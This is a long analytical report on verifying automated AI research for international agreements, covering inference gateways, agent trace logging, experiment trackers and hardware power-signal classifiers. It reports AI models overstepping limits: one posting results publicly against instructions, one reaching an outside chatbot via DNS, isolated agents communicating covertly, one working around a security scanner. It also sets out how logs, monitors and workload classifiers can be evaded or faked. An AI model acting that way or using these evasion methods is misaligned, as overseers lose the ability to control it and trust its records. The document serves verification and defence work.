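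However, the engines change too. In a job advertisement for a software engineer, OpenAI describes a "rapidly evolving inference stack" and checks that every engine version must pass before release to production or research. Another OpenAI advertisement is for someone to turn new model designs into high-performance inference systems for its researchers. A central release process is a natural place for a verifier to inspect new versions, but the verifier might have to do so often, and every new kind of engine would need the logging code before anybody used it.

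### The gateway on the three tests

Coverage is good for agents that use the company's approved engines. However, Control Room records only research use and leaves out the service for outside customers, which already has its own means of shutting models down. An agent could also do AI research through that service, so a verifier would need records from both.

Control Room also gives a real example of a company choosing to fail closed, since OpenAI was willing to let a fault in one service halt model output across its research. But the system halts output when an engine can't get permission to answer, and a verifier would need it to halt output when logging fails. An engine could have permission to answer while a full disk prevented it from storing the request. To close this gap, the engine would have to wait for the verifier's receipt before releasing each reply.

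The wait for receipts need not be long. If each receipt took 0.2 seconds to arrive from another country, the 2,000 requests in the example would take less than seven minutes longer in total, even if the agent made them one after another. The volume of receipts would be a bigger problem during reinforcement learning, when a model may make a great many attempts at once. Using a single hash for a batch of requests could reduce the load.

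The gateway is weakest on tamper resistance. Control Room gives individual jobs no authority over model output, which helps OpenAI control its agents and catch its researchers' mistakes. But OpenAI itself can change the engines, the central service and the safety cases, so a foreign verifier would still need attestation of the engines and its own copies of the hashes.

If the inference engine kept the log, the code that the log depends on would also be hard to inspect. The engine is a large program because it has to divide a model among many accelerators and schedule thousands of requests efficiently. A small separate logger could sit in front of the engine and pass on only the requests it had recorded. The verifier would still have to make sure that nothing could reach the engine by another route.

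The public claims about how well Control Room works come from OpenAI. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often the system has stopped jobs or how many of the alarms were false. The public descriptions also don't make clear how much of each prompt and reply OpenAI keeps, or for how long. The Hugging Face replay proves only that OpenAI kept the records of a serious incident, which any company would have reason to do.

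At present, outsiders mostly have to ask companies for information. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that the US Congress had sent 23 questions and received a partial answer. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but it was unclear whether this applied to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the model responsible was internal and had never been on the market. Most requests that matter for automated research also come from inside the company.

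### Work that never reaches the gateway

The gateway records the discussion of an experiment, but often not the experiment itself. train.py ran on 64 accelerators from 09:00 to 15:00 and needed no replies from an existing model. If the training ran as a separate job, it could have continued until 15:00 even if someone had stopped the agent's job in Control Room at 10:00. The agent could not then have interpreted the results, but a person could have.

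An agent could also write one program that tests 500 settings overnight. The gateway would log the program's text, but it would have no record of how many tests finished until the agent asked the model about them. It would log more of a reinforcement learning run, because the model's attempts at each task are model output, but it would not directly record the step that changes the model.

This blind spot would matter less under an agreement that banned all training, because train.py would be a violation regardless of why the agent wrote it. Lui calls methods of establishing that the monitored chips only run permitted models "inference-only verification", and warns against staking most technical and political effort on this approach. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that the tools are not ready to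 deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centers down.

The gateway also does not record models that run on engines outside it. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for models running outside Control Room, so the company treats this as a real possibility. A verifier could not rely on the operator's checks and would need evidence from lower layers.

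Agents can also get help from models hosted elsewhere. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached an outside chatbot during training through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The company's engines could record what its own model wrote, but not the computation behind the chatbot's replies, which ran on someone else's machines.

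A subtler weakness of the job identifier is that a job can use a valid one for work its safety case doesn't cover. Control Room issues the number, so a job cannot make one up, but the job's own code selects the safety case and attaches the number to each request. With an ordinary gateway, the requester may be able to type any label. Suppose a researcher registers J-5521 under an approved safety case for medical models, then gives the agent the task "cut training cost". The engine would find a valid identifier and answer all 2,000 requests. To discover the mismatch, somebody would have to compare the text of the requests with the safety case, which is impossible if the company has kept only metadata.

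## The case for logging in agent orchestration software

The orchestration software gives the agent its task, creates the files the agent asks for, submits its jobs and returns the results. A log at this layer can therefore contain the whole course of the research in the example experiment: the task "cut training cost", the plan to try rule B, the code of train.py, the job on 64 accelerators and the conclusion that rule B was better. An inference gateway can store every word of the experiment's 2,000 requests, but it doesn't carry out any of the agent's actions.

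For an agreement that restricts research by topic, the orchestration record is the closest thing to a lab notebook that a verifier could request. The drawback is that the operator's own staff write the software that produces the record.

### A trace of the experiment

Developers usually store an agent's work as a trace, a set of linked records called spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a model call or tool use, and has a start time, an end time and an identifier. It also contains the identifier of its parent, the operation that started it. An inspector can use these links to reconstruct what started each operation, even when several agents worked at once.

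OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring software, has drafted standard names for these operations. The table uses that format to show eight invented spans from the example. Span 1.2 is a second agent that the first one started in order to write the code, and spans 1.2.1 and 1.2.2 are its children.

| Span | Recorded by default | Recorded only if the developer turns content on |
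|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent "research-assistant", 08:10–15:40 | Task: "cut training cost" |
| 1.1 | chat research-model-7, 08:12, token counts | "Try update rule B" |
| 1.2 | invoke_agent "coder", 08:35–08:56 | "Write a program to compare rule B with the old rule" |
| 1.2.1 | chat research-model-7, 08:41, token counts | The text of train.py |
| 1.2.2 | execute_tool "create_file", 08:41 | File name and contents |
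| 1.3 | execute_tool "submit_job", 08:57 | 64 accelerators, 6 hours; reply: job 88213 |
| 1.4 | execute_tool "read_file", 15:05 | Errors of 2.31 and 2.38 |
| 1.5 | chat research-model-7, 15:39, token counts | "Keep rule B" |

The full trace would have more than 2,000 spans, because each model call gets its own. The right-hand column contains nearly everything that interests a verifier, and it would be empty under the default settings.

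### What the common format leaves out

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two things in every record of an agent's work, the type of operation and the model's provider. Software should add the names of the agent and the model if it has them, and the project recommends including token counts. The agent's instructions, the messages it received and its replies are "opt-in", so the software should leave them out unless the developer asks for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the inputs and results of tools opt-in.

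The project's reasons are that this content is often large and sensitive, and storing it can be expensive or legally awkward. Developers can leave the content out, put it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put references in the spans. Separate storage would suit an agreement in which the verifier receives only hashes of the text, but OpenTelemetry had not yet settled on a standard format for the references.

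The default settings also leave out job numbers, which are useful for linking a trace to other records. Job number 88213 is part of a tool's result, so a default trace shows that the agent used "submit_job" at 08:57 but not which job it started.

Turning on content logging does not guarantee that the content is accurate. The application supplies the agent's name and description as free text, and developers may shorten or filter the messages. They can also install a hook, which is their own code that may change the content before the software records it. Companies have good reasons to do this, such as removing customers' personal details. But a hook could also replace "cut training cost" with "adapt radiology model" in every span, and the result would still follow the format.

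The format is still changing. Most of the fields for AI had the status "Development" in April, and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* now directs readers to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, a company that sells software for running AI models, describes the conventions as an emerging vocabulary rather than a finished schema. TrueFoundry lists planning among the standard agent operations, and a guide by the database company Greptime (2026) covers spans for whole workflows. Both additions would help a verifier learn what the agent intended as well as what it did. An agreement could require one fixed version of the format, but developers would then have to fit new kinds of agent into old fields.

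### Experiment trackers and code repositories

The trace records that the agent started train.py and later read two numbers, but not what happened inside the training job during the six hours in between. Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, record much of what the trace misses. The training program sends the tracker its settings at the start and its error at regular intervals, and the tracker can also store the version of the code and the finished model.

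In the example, the tracker could contain one curve for rule B and another for the old rule, so an inspector could check whether the final errors of 2.31 and 2.38 fit the rest of each run. It would also include failed experiments, unless somebody deleted them. Because the record comes from the training program, the tracker covers experiments that people start by hand as well as those that agents start. Its weakness is that whoever writes train.py decides what the program sends to the tracker, and can have it send nothing.

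Code repositories add a history of changes. Git, the most common system, stores each change as a commit with the author's name, a date and a short message. An inspector could compare two commits and find the exact lines where rule B differs from the old rule. The inspector could also check whether the company later added rule B to the code for its main models, which is better evidence of the experiment's importance than anything the agent wrote about it.

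Git links its commits in a hash chain, but an operator with the only copy can rebuild it. Git also accepts any name and date that the author's software supplies.

A copy is much harder to withdraw once someone else has it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model looked for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. It found a better schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much training adjusts a model at each step. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the model also posted them to a public GitHub repository. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

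### What companies have concluded from their records

Companies could also measure automation by asking researchers how much AI helps them. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evaluation group METR's assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Two companies have since published measures based on records of the work.

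Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its research and development at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

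According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack and other documentation. Neither Mint nor Raj identifies the other documentation or says whether it included agent traces. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

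If Claude tends to exaggerate its own contribution, 26% is too high. The increase since February would be more reliable than the 26% figure if Anthropic used the same model and instructions to rate both months. A verifier could check the ratings by having people rate a sample of the same records, but would need access to those records.

The second case is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which used several kinds of record:

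| Measure | Record used | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Tokens from coding agents, sorted into six phases of research | Every type grew from January to August; high-level planning remained a minimal share |
| Success at tasks | Agent sessions, judged by an AI classifier | Success rates generally rose from January to July |
| Experiments per active experimenter | A count that began in January 2025; the main text does not name its source | Highest ever in August |
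| Requests for technical help | Posts in an internal channel | Fell as use of agents grew |
| Computing power for reinforcement learning | GPU allocation by class of model | Moved between models when OpenAI restricted one of them |

The session records also showed that in the last six months, researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A regulator would need this kind of detail to distinguish assisted from automated research, and token counts alone cannot provide it.

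The last row of the table shows why labels matter. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and over the following week the GPU allocation for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total use in the workloads that OpenAI analysed hardly changed, so power meters on those accelerators would probably have registered little difference. OpenAI also reports that most of the Astra-class computing from 20 July to 6 August was meant to test safety and security improvements, which it could report only because somebody had recorded or reconstructed the purpose of that computing.

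Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's repositories in May 2026. That is much more than the 26% of work that Claude led in August, partly because writing code is only one stage of research. A verifier that counted commits would therefore get a very different picture of automation from one that read the task histories.

Session records can also be analysed in bulk without much human reading. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from around 235,000 people, using a method designed to protect their privacy. As a compromise, an agreement could similarly let the verifier's software read the full traces but release only totals by category. Both sides would have to trust the software, and the totals would be reliable only if the company supplied genuine sessions.

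All these measures apply to a company that wants to understand its own work. The people compiling them can ask a colleague when a record makes no sense, and they gain nothing by hiding a project from their own index. A foreign verifier can't rely on the company's staff to explain confusing records or to index every project.

The level of automation to look for also matters. METR thinks the argument in Anthropic's risk report does not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. If so, an agreement that applied only to fully autonomous agents would miss most of the activity that Anthropic now rates as AL3 or AL4.

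### What the records miss

The example trace starts at 08:10 with the task "cut training cost". A researcher may have chosen that task over lunch, after a colleague explained why the old rule wasted computing power. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Those decisions may be the most important evidence of what a company is trying to achieve, and an agent framework may contain none of them. Including Slack, as Anthropic did, captures some of the discussion but not what people say aloud.

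The decline in OpenAI's support channel suggests the gap may be narrowing in some areas. If researchers take their technical questions to agents instead of colleagues, more of their reasoning ends up in agent sessions.

Some agent work also takes place outside the framework that keeps the log. OpenAI's measures of coding agents cover most but not all usage, because its researchers' tools change quickly. The log can also miss work inside the framework. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, developers should manually add recording for any tool that the automatic software does not cover, so a new tool for starting experiments might leave no spans until a developer added it.

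Agents can also exchange information through channels that the framework doesn't manage, such as shared files. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated through a channel the company had not approved. In the example, a second agent could leave the idea for rule B in a shared folder. The first agent's trace would show it opening a file, and an inspector would have to find out who wrote it and why.

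Finally, a trace contains the reasons an agent states, which may not be all its reasons. If an agent never writes down why it preferred rule B, logging software can't store the explanation. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable, and it also warns that more capable systems in general can become harder to monitor.

Stated reasons can still be revealing. In one incident that OpenAI describes, a model worked around a security scanner and stated that aim both to its user and in its reasoning. The incident also shows why an inspector would need the whole trace, since each step could look acceptable on its own and only the sequence showed what the model was doing. OpenAI responded by building a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action. An inspector who received a random one percent of the spans from the example might see a file opened,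 a job submitted and a few token counts, none of which would look like restricted research.

### The three tests at the top of the stack

Anthropic comes close to full monitoring coverage on its most-used internal platform. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time, and Mint reports that all their actions passed through a monitor before execution. The monitor blocked somewhat over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A verifier could put a logger at the same point, so that no action went ahead without a record.

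Logging in an orchestration platform would cover only the agents on that platform. A researcher can build a simple agent without an official framework by writing a short script that repeatedly calls a model and runs the code it returns. An agreement could require the gateway to refuse any request that lacks a registered trace, much as Control Room refuses requests from stopped jobs. But the script could still attach a genuine trace identifier that belongs to different work.

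The volume of records is another obstacle. Anthropic's second monitoring system, which reviews activity afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today reports that it flags one to two in every 1,000, which would mean it reviews roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 cases a week reach a person. With complete coverage, a verifier would therefore have to rely on classifiers to choose what inspectors read.

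Logging in agent orchestration software is easier to tamper with than logging at any other layer. As Greptime shows, a programmer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models by adding a single command to the program. Anyone who can edit the program can stop the recording by deleting that command, without having to break into anything.

Agents may be able to alter the log too. Recording software often runs inside the same program as the agent's framework, and a coding agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to edit the software's settings or the stored log. Agents also write much of their companies' code, which could come to include the logging code. Sending each span straight to another computer, where agents can add entries but not edit them, would protect against most of this, but the operator controls that computer and could still alter the log.

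The operator could also alter a record before sending it, because OpenTelemetry's software normally sends a span when the operation ends. In the example, the span containing the task would stay on the agent's machine from 08:10 until 15:40. By then, the operator would know how the experiment had turned out and could substitute a more innocent description of the task. A verifier would therefore want a hash of the task before the agent began.

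By default, this kind of logging also lets the agent keep running when records are lost. The software puts finished spans in a queue and discards new ones if the queue is full. An agreement would have to require the agent to pause until the verifier's receipt arrived.

The trusted computing base is too large for a verifier to inspect even once, let alone after each change. It includes the framework, its tools and hooks, the recording library, the programming language they run in and the operating system. Attestation could prove that an approved version was running, but researchers would have to wait for approval before using each new tool.

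### The cost of a fake history

Supporters of logging at this layer can reply that faking a project's history is harder than changing its label. Suppose the operator changes the task to "adapt radiology model". An inspector who opens train.py will find code that trains a language model and uses no X-rays. If the operator replaces the code, the error curves in the tracker will not match it. The operator would also have to make the commits, the staff messages and the next week's experiments fit the false task, and dozens of people might have to keep their accounts consistent for months.

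This argument is reasonable if the operator is careless or has to change its records in a hurry after an inspector asks for them, but less convincing if the operator plans ahead and has capable models. Research agents are meant to keep code, results and notes consistent over thousands of steps. An agent could rewrite a real trace to describe a permitted project, then check the result for contradictions.

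The computing cost also looks small. If faking a day's agent records took as many tokens as producing them, it would add about $600 a day for OpenAI's median researcher, which is little to a company that can afford frontier research. Running fake training jobs to produce believable curves would cost more, although the operator could reuse curves from genuine permitted experiments.

The evidence does not settle the question. Anthropic's and OpenAI's measures show that large bodies of work records exist and that models can read them, but neither company tested whether its method would detect invented records. A useful experiment would give one team a budget to disguise a real research history, then ask a second team to pick out the fakes. The result would probably change as models improved, so somebody would have to repeat the experiment.

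Re-running the agent is an unreliable way to check the record. When OpenAI replayed some of its internal cases, it cautioned that a model might not take the same actions again, because of randomness and because engineers could not reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. A different outcome would not prove that the first record was false. Re-running train.py is more informative, because a verifier could use about 384 accelerator-hours to test whether rule B produces an error near 2.31.

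That would confirm a result the operator had chosen to disclose. An operator could hide a restricted project without faking any history, by keeping honest, detailed and consistent records of its permitted work and running the restricted project from a private script with recording turned off.

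## What hardware signals reveal about the workload

An operator can switch off its agent logs for a private project, but the project still has to run on accelerators, whose physical effects a verifier can measure. The dispute is over how much the verifier can learn from these measurements without the operator's own account of the work.

In most experiments, researchers have tried only to determine from hardware signals whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. They call this workload classification. Several teams tested it in 2026, including against operators who try to make training look like permitted work.

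### Why training looks different from inference

When a language model produces output, each token passes through the model's layers from first to last. This forward pass is all the arithmetic in inference. Training adds two steps. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to calculate how each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) contributed to the error. In the weight update, it uses the result to change the weights.

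The backward pass needs about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much as inference for the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical limit on hiding training, because arithmetic uses energy. But a verifier with a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that drew 640 watts for an hour could have trained on some amount of text or run inference on about three times as much.

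Changes from moment to moment are more informative. During training, the weight update moves a lot of data through memory but does comparatively little arithmetic, so the current dips briefly. Inference has no such step. When many accelerators train one model together, they also alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that power falls by roughly 30% while the chips synchronize, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls at regular intervals. Chips that serve users show no comparable pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

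Inference can resemble training. It has two stages: prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt at once, and decode, in which it writes the reply one token at a time. Memory speed limits decode, but prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, as training does. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte of data moved. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. A verifier therefore can't rely on a chip's average load and has to look at how the load changes over time.

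### Readings from the chip's own counters

Rahman and Tajdari collected the nine once-a-second readings described earlier during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs totaled about 117 GPU-hours.

| Kind of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models of up to 70 billion parameters |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
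| Inference | 352 | Chat models, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

They cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, such as the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. A random forest of 400 decision trees then labelled each window. Each tree sorts the window using a series of yes-or-no questions, then votes on the label.

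On runs it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the AI training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. Five-second windows worked almost as well. Rahman and Tajdari also withheld all the data from one GPU model at a time and tested the classifier on that model. For undisguised work, accuracy was at least 99.4%, so a verifier might not need a separate classifier for every kind of chip.

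The 98.2% figure covers nearly all the runs, including the disguised ones. But the classifier could usually learn from other runs that used the same disguise, and a real operator would not supply such examples in advance.

To find out how much this matters, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds designing new disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. A classifier trained only on ordinary workloads did badly and missed one kind of disguised training completely. After retraining, it caught every kind it had already seen. On kinds withheld from training, its mean accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the disguises designed using knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. It detected those hardest cases 43–87% of the time.

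A verifier would therefore want to keep its classifier secret, which is awkward in a treaty where both sides expect to inspect the equipment.

Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much less successful. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of them, even when it had not seen that kind of disguise before, partly because traffic between the chips was another sign of training. This is encouraging for detecting an experiment like the one on 64 accelerators, but that example uses eight servers with eight accelerators each, and Rahman and Tajdari tested only a single server with up to eight GPUs. They also left out some common data center work, such as serving many users at once. Every result assumes that the operator has not falsified the counters, and preventing that would require the hardware safeguards discussed earlier.

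Measuring power outside the GPU can help even when the GPU's counters are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by a desktop computer's GPU with readings from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary work, the two rose and fell almost watt for watt. But under some of the disguises, the CPU was working hard, which added 100 watts or more to the wall reading that the GPU's counters did not include.

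### A probe on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 instead of reading the chip's counters. The operator's software has no part in this measurement, so it can't report false values, and the operator can disguise the workload only by changing the work itself.

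Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, at about 10 million samples a second. The recordings covered inference and three forms of training on 17 language models, plus 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right about 55% of the time.

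The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Most of the useful signal was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one sample in 256. So a verifier could probably use much slower and cheaper recording equipment than they did.

They then made 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise. In each test, the classifier had examples of three kinds and had to detect the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the hardest one, varying across the 17 models. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically for detecting the weight update, which raised detection of this disguise to at least 98%.

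That improvement shows that the signal already contained the evidence. It doesn't show that the rule would catch a new disguise, since the researchers wrote it after seeing how this one evaded detection. They also set the rule's threshold so that it would not flag any of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, so the absence of extra false alarms on those recordings proves little.

In tests on four models, disguised training ran 28–69% slower than undisguised training of the same model. For a developer training a frontier model for months, a slowdown of that size could mean buying thousands more chips. It would be a smaller problem for research. At the same rates, the example experiment would need roughly 530 to 1,250 accelerator-hours instead of 384, so the 64 chips would finish in 8 to 20 hours instead of 6. An operator could easily wait until the next morning for the result.

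The probe has practical drawbacks for the verifier too. Somebody has to attach it to every monitored chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### Classifiers on unfamiliar work

Classifiers are often less accurate on workloads that differ from their training examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on new recordings of an H200 running a much smaller language model. The classifier trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs of one kind of hidden training, but it also labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary workloads wrongly flagged only 2.4% of the prefill, but it missed one of the hidden runs completely.

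The comparison is not entirely fair, because the new recordings used a different sampling rate and different filtering. But a verifier's equipment would also differ from the laboratory's, and nothing about either classifier showed in advance which way it would fail. The 97% accuracy therefore applies to a particular set of workloads and may not hold in a new data center.

The same paper tests another approach, in which the verifier records the operator's permitted work in advance and then flags anything that looks different, so the classifier needs no examples of hidden training. The test used 23.4 hours of recordings, some to set up the system and others to evaluate it. The classifier caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

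But the chip was serving requests for only about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but with so little data, the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

This method also depends on the operator declaring each kind of work and the verifier recording all of them under supervision. If a declared workload was missing from the recordings, the system sometimes raised constant alarms, which made the mistake obvious. In other tests, incomplete or contaminated recordings left it unable to detect hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Recordings from a single day were not enough either, since a system based on them flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

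An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI calculations not on the declared list, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. That may be what a verifier wants if the agreement requires operators to declare everything. But the test involved one small model and three permitted states: reading prompts, writing replies and idling. A research cluster where agents write new programs all day would have a much longer list, and somebody would have to keep adding to it.

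### One alarm in four

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a facility has 10,000 GPUs, and 100 of them are secretly training a model. The verifier checks one 30-second window from each GPU, using a classifier with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured.

| What the GPU is doing | GPUs | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret training | 100 | 98.9% | 99 |
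| Permitted work other than training | 9,900 | 3.06% | 303 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 402 |

Of the 402 alarms, 99 are correct, or about one in four. In the original study, about 97% of the windows flagged as training really were training, but more than 60% of the runs were training runs, compared with 1% in the imagined facility.

The proportion of correct alarms falls further if the violation is smaller or better hidden. If only the 64 GPUs in the example experiment were training, about one alarm in six would be correct. If all 100 GPUs used a disguise that the classifier detected 43% of the time, the proportion would be one in eight.

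The verifier can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a window, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for secret training would probably accept extra false alarms, while a cloud company would want to avoid accusing legitimate customers. How many false alarms a regulator can accept depends on what happens after each one. A computer might compare a flagged GPU with the scheduler's records in a fraction of a second, but sending an inspector to look at 303 wrongly flagged chips would take days, and the operator would soon complain.

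### What repeated readings change

The verifier can collect results from many 30-second windows before deciding whether a GPU is training. A six-hour experiment spans 720 windows on each GPU. If errors were independent across windows, a GPU that was training would be flagged in about 712 of them, and a GPU doing permitted work in about 22. The verifier could then investigate only the GPUs flagged in more than half their windows and would almost never be wrong.

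If the verifier investigates every flag, false alarms add up over repeated readings. A day has 2,880 windows, so at the same error rate a GPU doing permitted work would raise about 88 false alarms a day. The verifier therefore needs a rule for combining the windows.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A permitted program that looks like training at 10:00 will probably look like training at 10:01, because it is still running the same code. In the worst case, the 303 false alarms would come from the same 303 GPUs all day, and further readings would only make the verifier more confident in its mistakes. For example, averaging results over a week would not have corrected the classifier that labelled every window of prefill as training.

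Repetition helps with errors that vary from one window to the next. Kimpson and colleagues estimated how much, using simulated readings from a power meter for a whole data center. Their detector tracks the repeated rise and fall in a large training run's power draw, even as the rate of that cycle changes. When the training was not disguised, the detector found it in at least 96% of five-minute windows, while flagging 1% of windows without a large training run. A meter taking two readings a second was fast enough.

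Their most effective disguise hid training in 73% of the windows. Kimpson and colleagues then simulated 200 day-long runs with this disguise and combined the evidence from successive windows, using a rule designed to raise a false alarm on only about one innocent day in a thousand. The proportion of runs they caught rose with time:

| Time observed | Runs detected |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% |
| 6 hours | 75% |
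| 24 hours | 87% |

Most of the runs that went undetected for the day would have stayed undetected however long the meter ran, because their measurement windows looked too much like those of benign workloads. But in small-scale tests, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

These results are more useful for detecting long training runs than short experiments. An operator hiding a three-month run would have to escape detection every day, while a research team might have to escape it for only six hours. The team could also spread short experiments over different chips, so that no single chip yielded much evidence. A verifier would then have to combine evidence from across the facility, which none of the detection experiments tested.

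### Small experiments in a large facility

A single meter for the whole building is much easier to install than 10,000 probes, but it makes a small experiment hard to detect. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the hidden training run used 90% of the power that went to AI work. The innocent background activity that the detector was supposed to ignore included four smaller training runs, each using 1.25%. The example experiment would be smaller than any of those four, occupying 0.64% of the chips in a facility with 10,000.

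Other workloads can also produce periodic signals. Kimpson and colleagues mention large batches of inference, such as model evaluations, and servers that only process prompts. Both are common in AI research. The simulated readings also have not been compared with measurements from a real data center, because companies keep those private.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest other signs of frontier-scale training: the number of accelerators, steady use near their peak, and the pattern of communication between them. These signs would help find a run on thousands of chips, but a research experiment might use 64 chips for an afternoon and leave them idle while an agent reads the results.

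The electricity bill is even less informative. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and a load of that size doesn't by itself show that the site does any AI work.

Another idea is to compare the operator's declared work with the energy the chips used. The verifier can calculate how much energy the declared work should have taken, then how much other computing the remaining energy could have powered. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this with measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to find the largest amount of hidden computing that a perfectly accurate power meter could not rule out.

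The answer depends on how much energy each operation takes, which varies widely. The most energy-intensive operations measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, depending mostly on the chip's number format. Even within one common format, energy use varied by a factor of two depending on the values being multiplied. The verifier has to allow for that whole range, which leaves a lot of energy unaccounted for.

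In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the chip can do more operations per second in some other formats. An operator might not be able to reach this upper limit in practice, but the researchers constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. With the tightest restrictions they considered, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times capacity.

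Across 10,000 accelerators, a limit of 5.9% would allow about 14,000 accelerator-hours a day, enough to run the example experiment 37 times. Reaching even that limit requires the operator's account of its work, and the calculation assumes that the declared work actually ran.

### Testing a chip that nobody trusts

The counter experiments need protected hardware and the probes need access to the power supply, but the timing puzzles in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* need neither. The researchers considered several situations, including one in which the operator has modified both the server and the GPU's firmware.

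The puzzles test different parts of the chip. One kind uses many cores at once, another consists of steps that the chip must do in order, and a third requires multiplying large matrices. The matrix puzzle is the closest to AI work, because more than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication. The chip has special circuits for this, and if other work is already using them, the chip should take longer to solve the puzzle.

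The researchers call the results heuristic indicators of usage and do not present them as proof against a determined adversary. Some of the tests also use considerable power.

Since a delay doesn't identify the other work, timing tests might be best suited to checking claims that chips are idle. In the earlier example of compute accounting, a registry left 384 accelerator-hours unexplained, and the operator said the chips had been switched on but unused. Timing tests at random moments during those hours could have shown whether that was plausible, but they can't be run afterward.

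### Identifying the model

More detailed signals can sometimes narrow down which model is running. WAVE, a system Rahman and Tajdari published in 2026, uses 24 performance counters to distinguish families of models during inference, and it was right 87–93% of the time. But the work took 13 to 54 times as long while the readings were being collected. WAVE collected them with a tool designed for finding faults in programs, which no company would leave running on a production cluster. WAVE might still be useful for occasional checks on a few chips.

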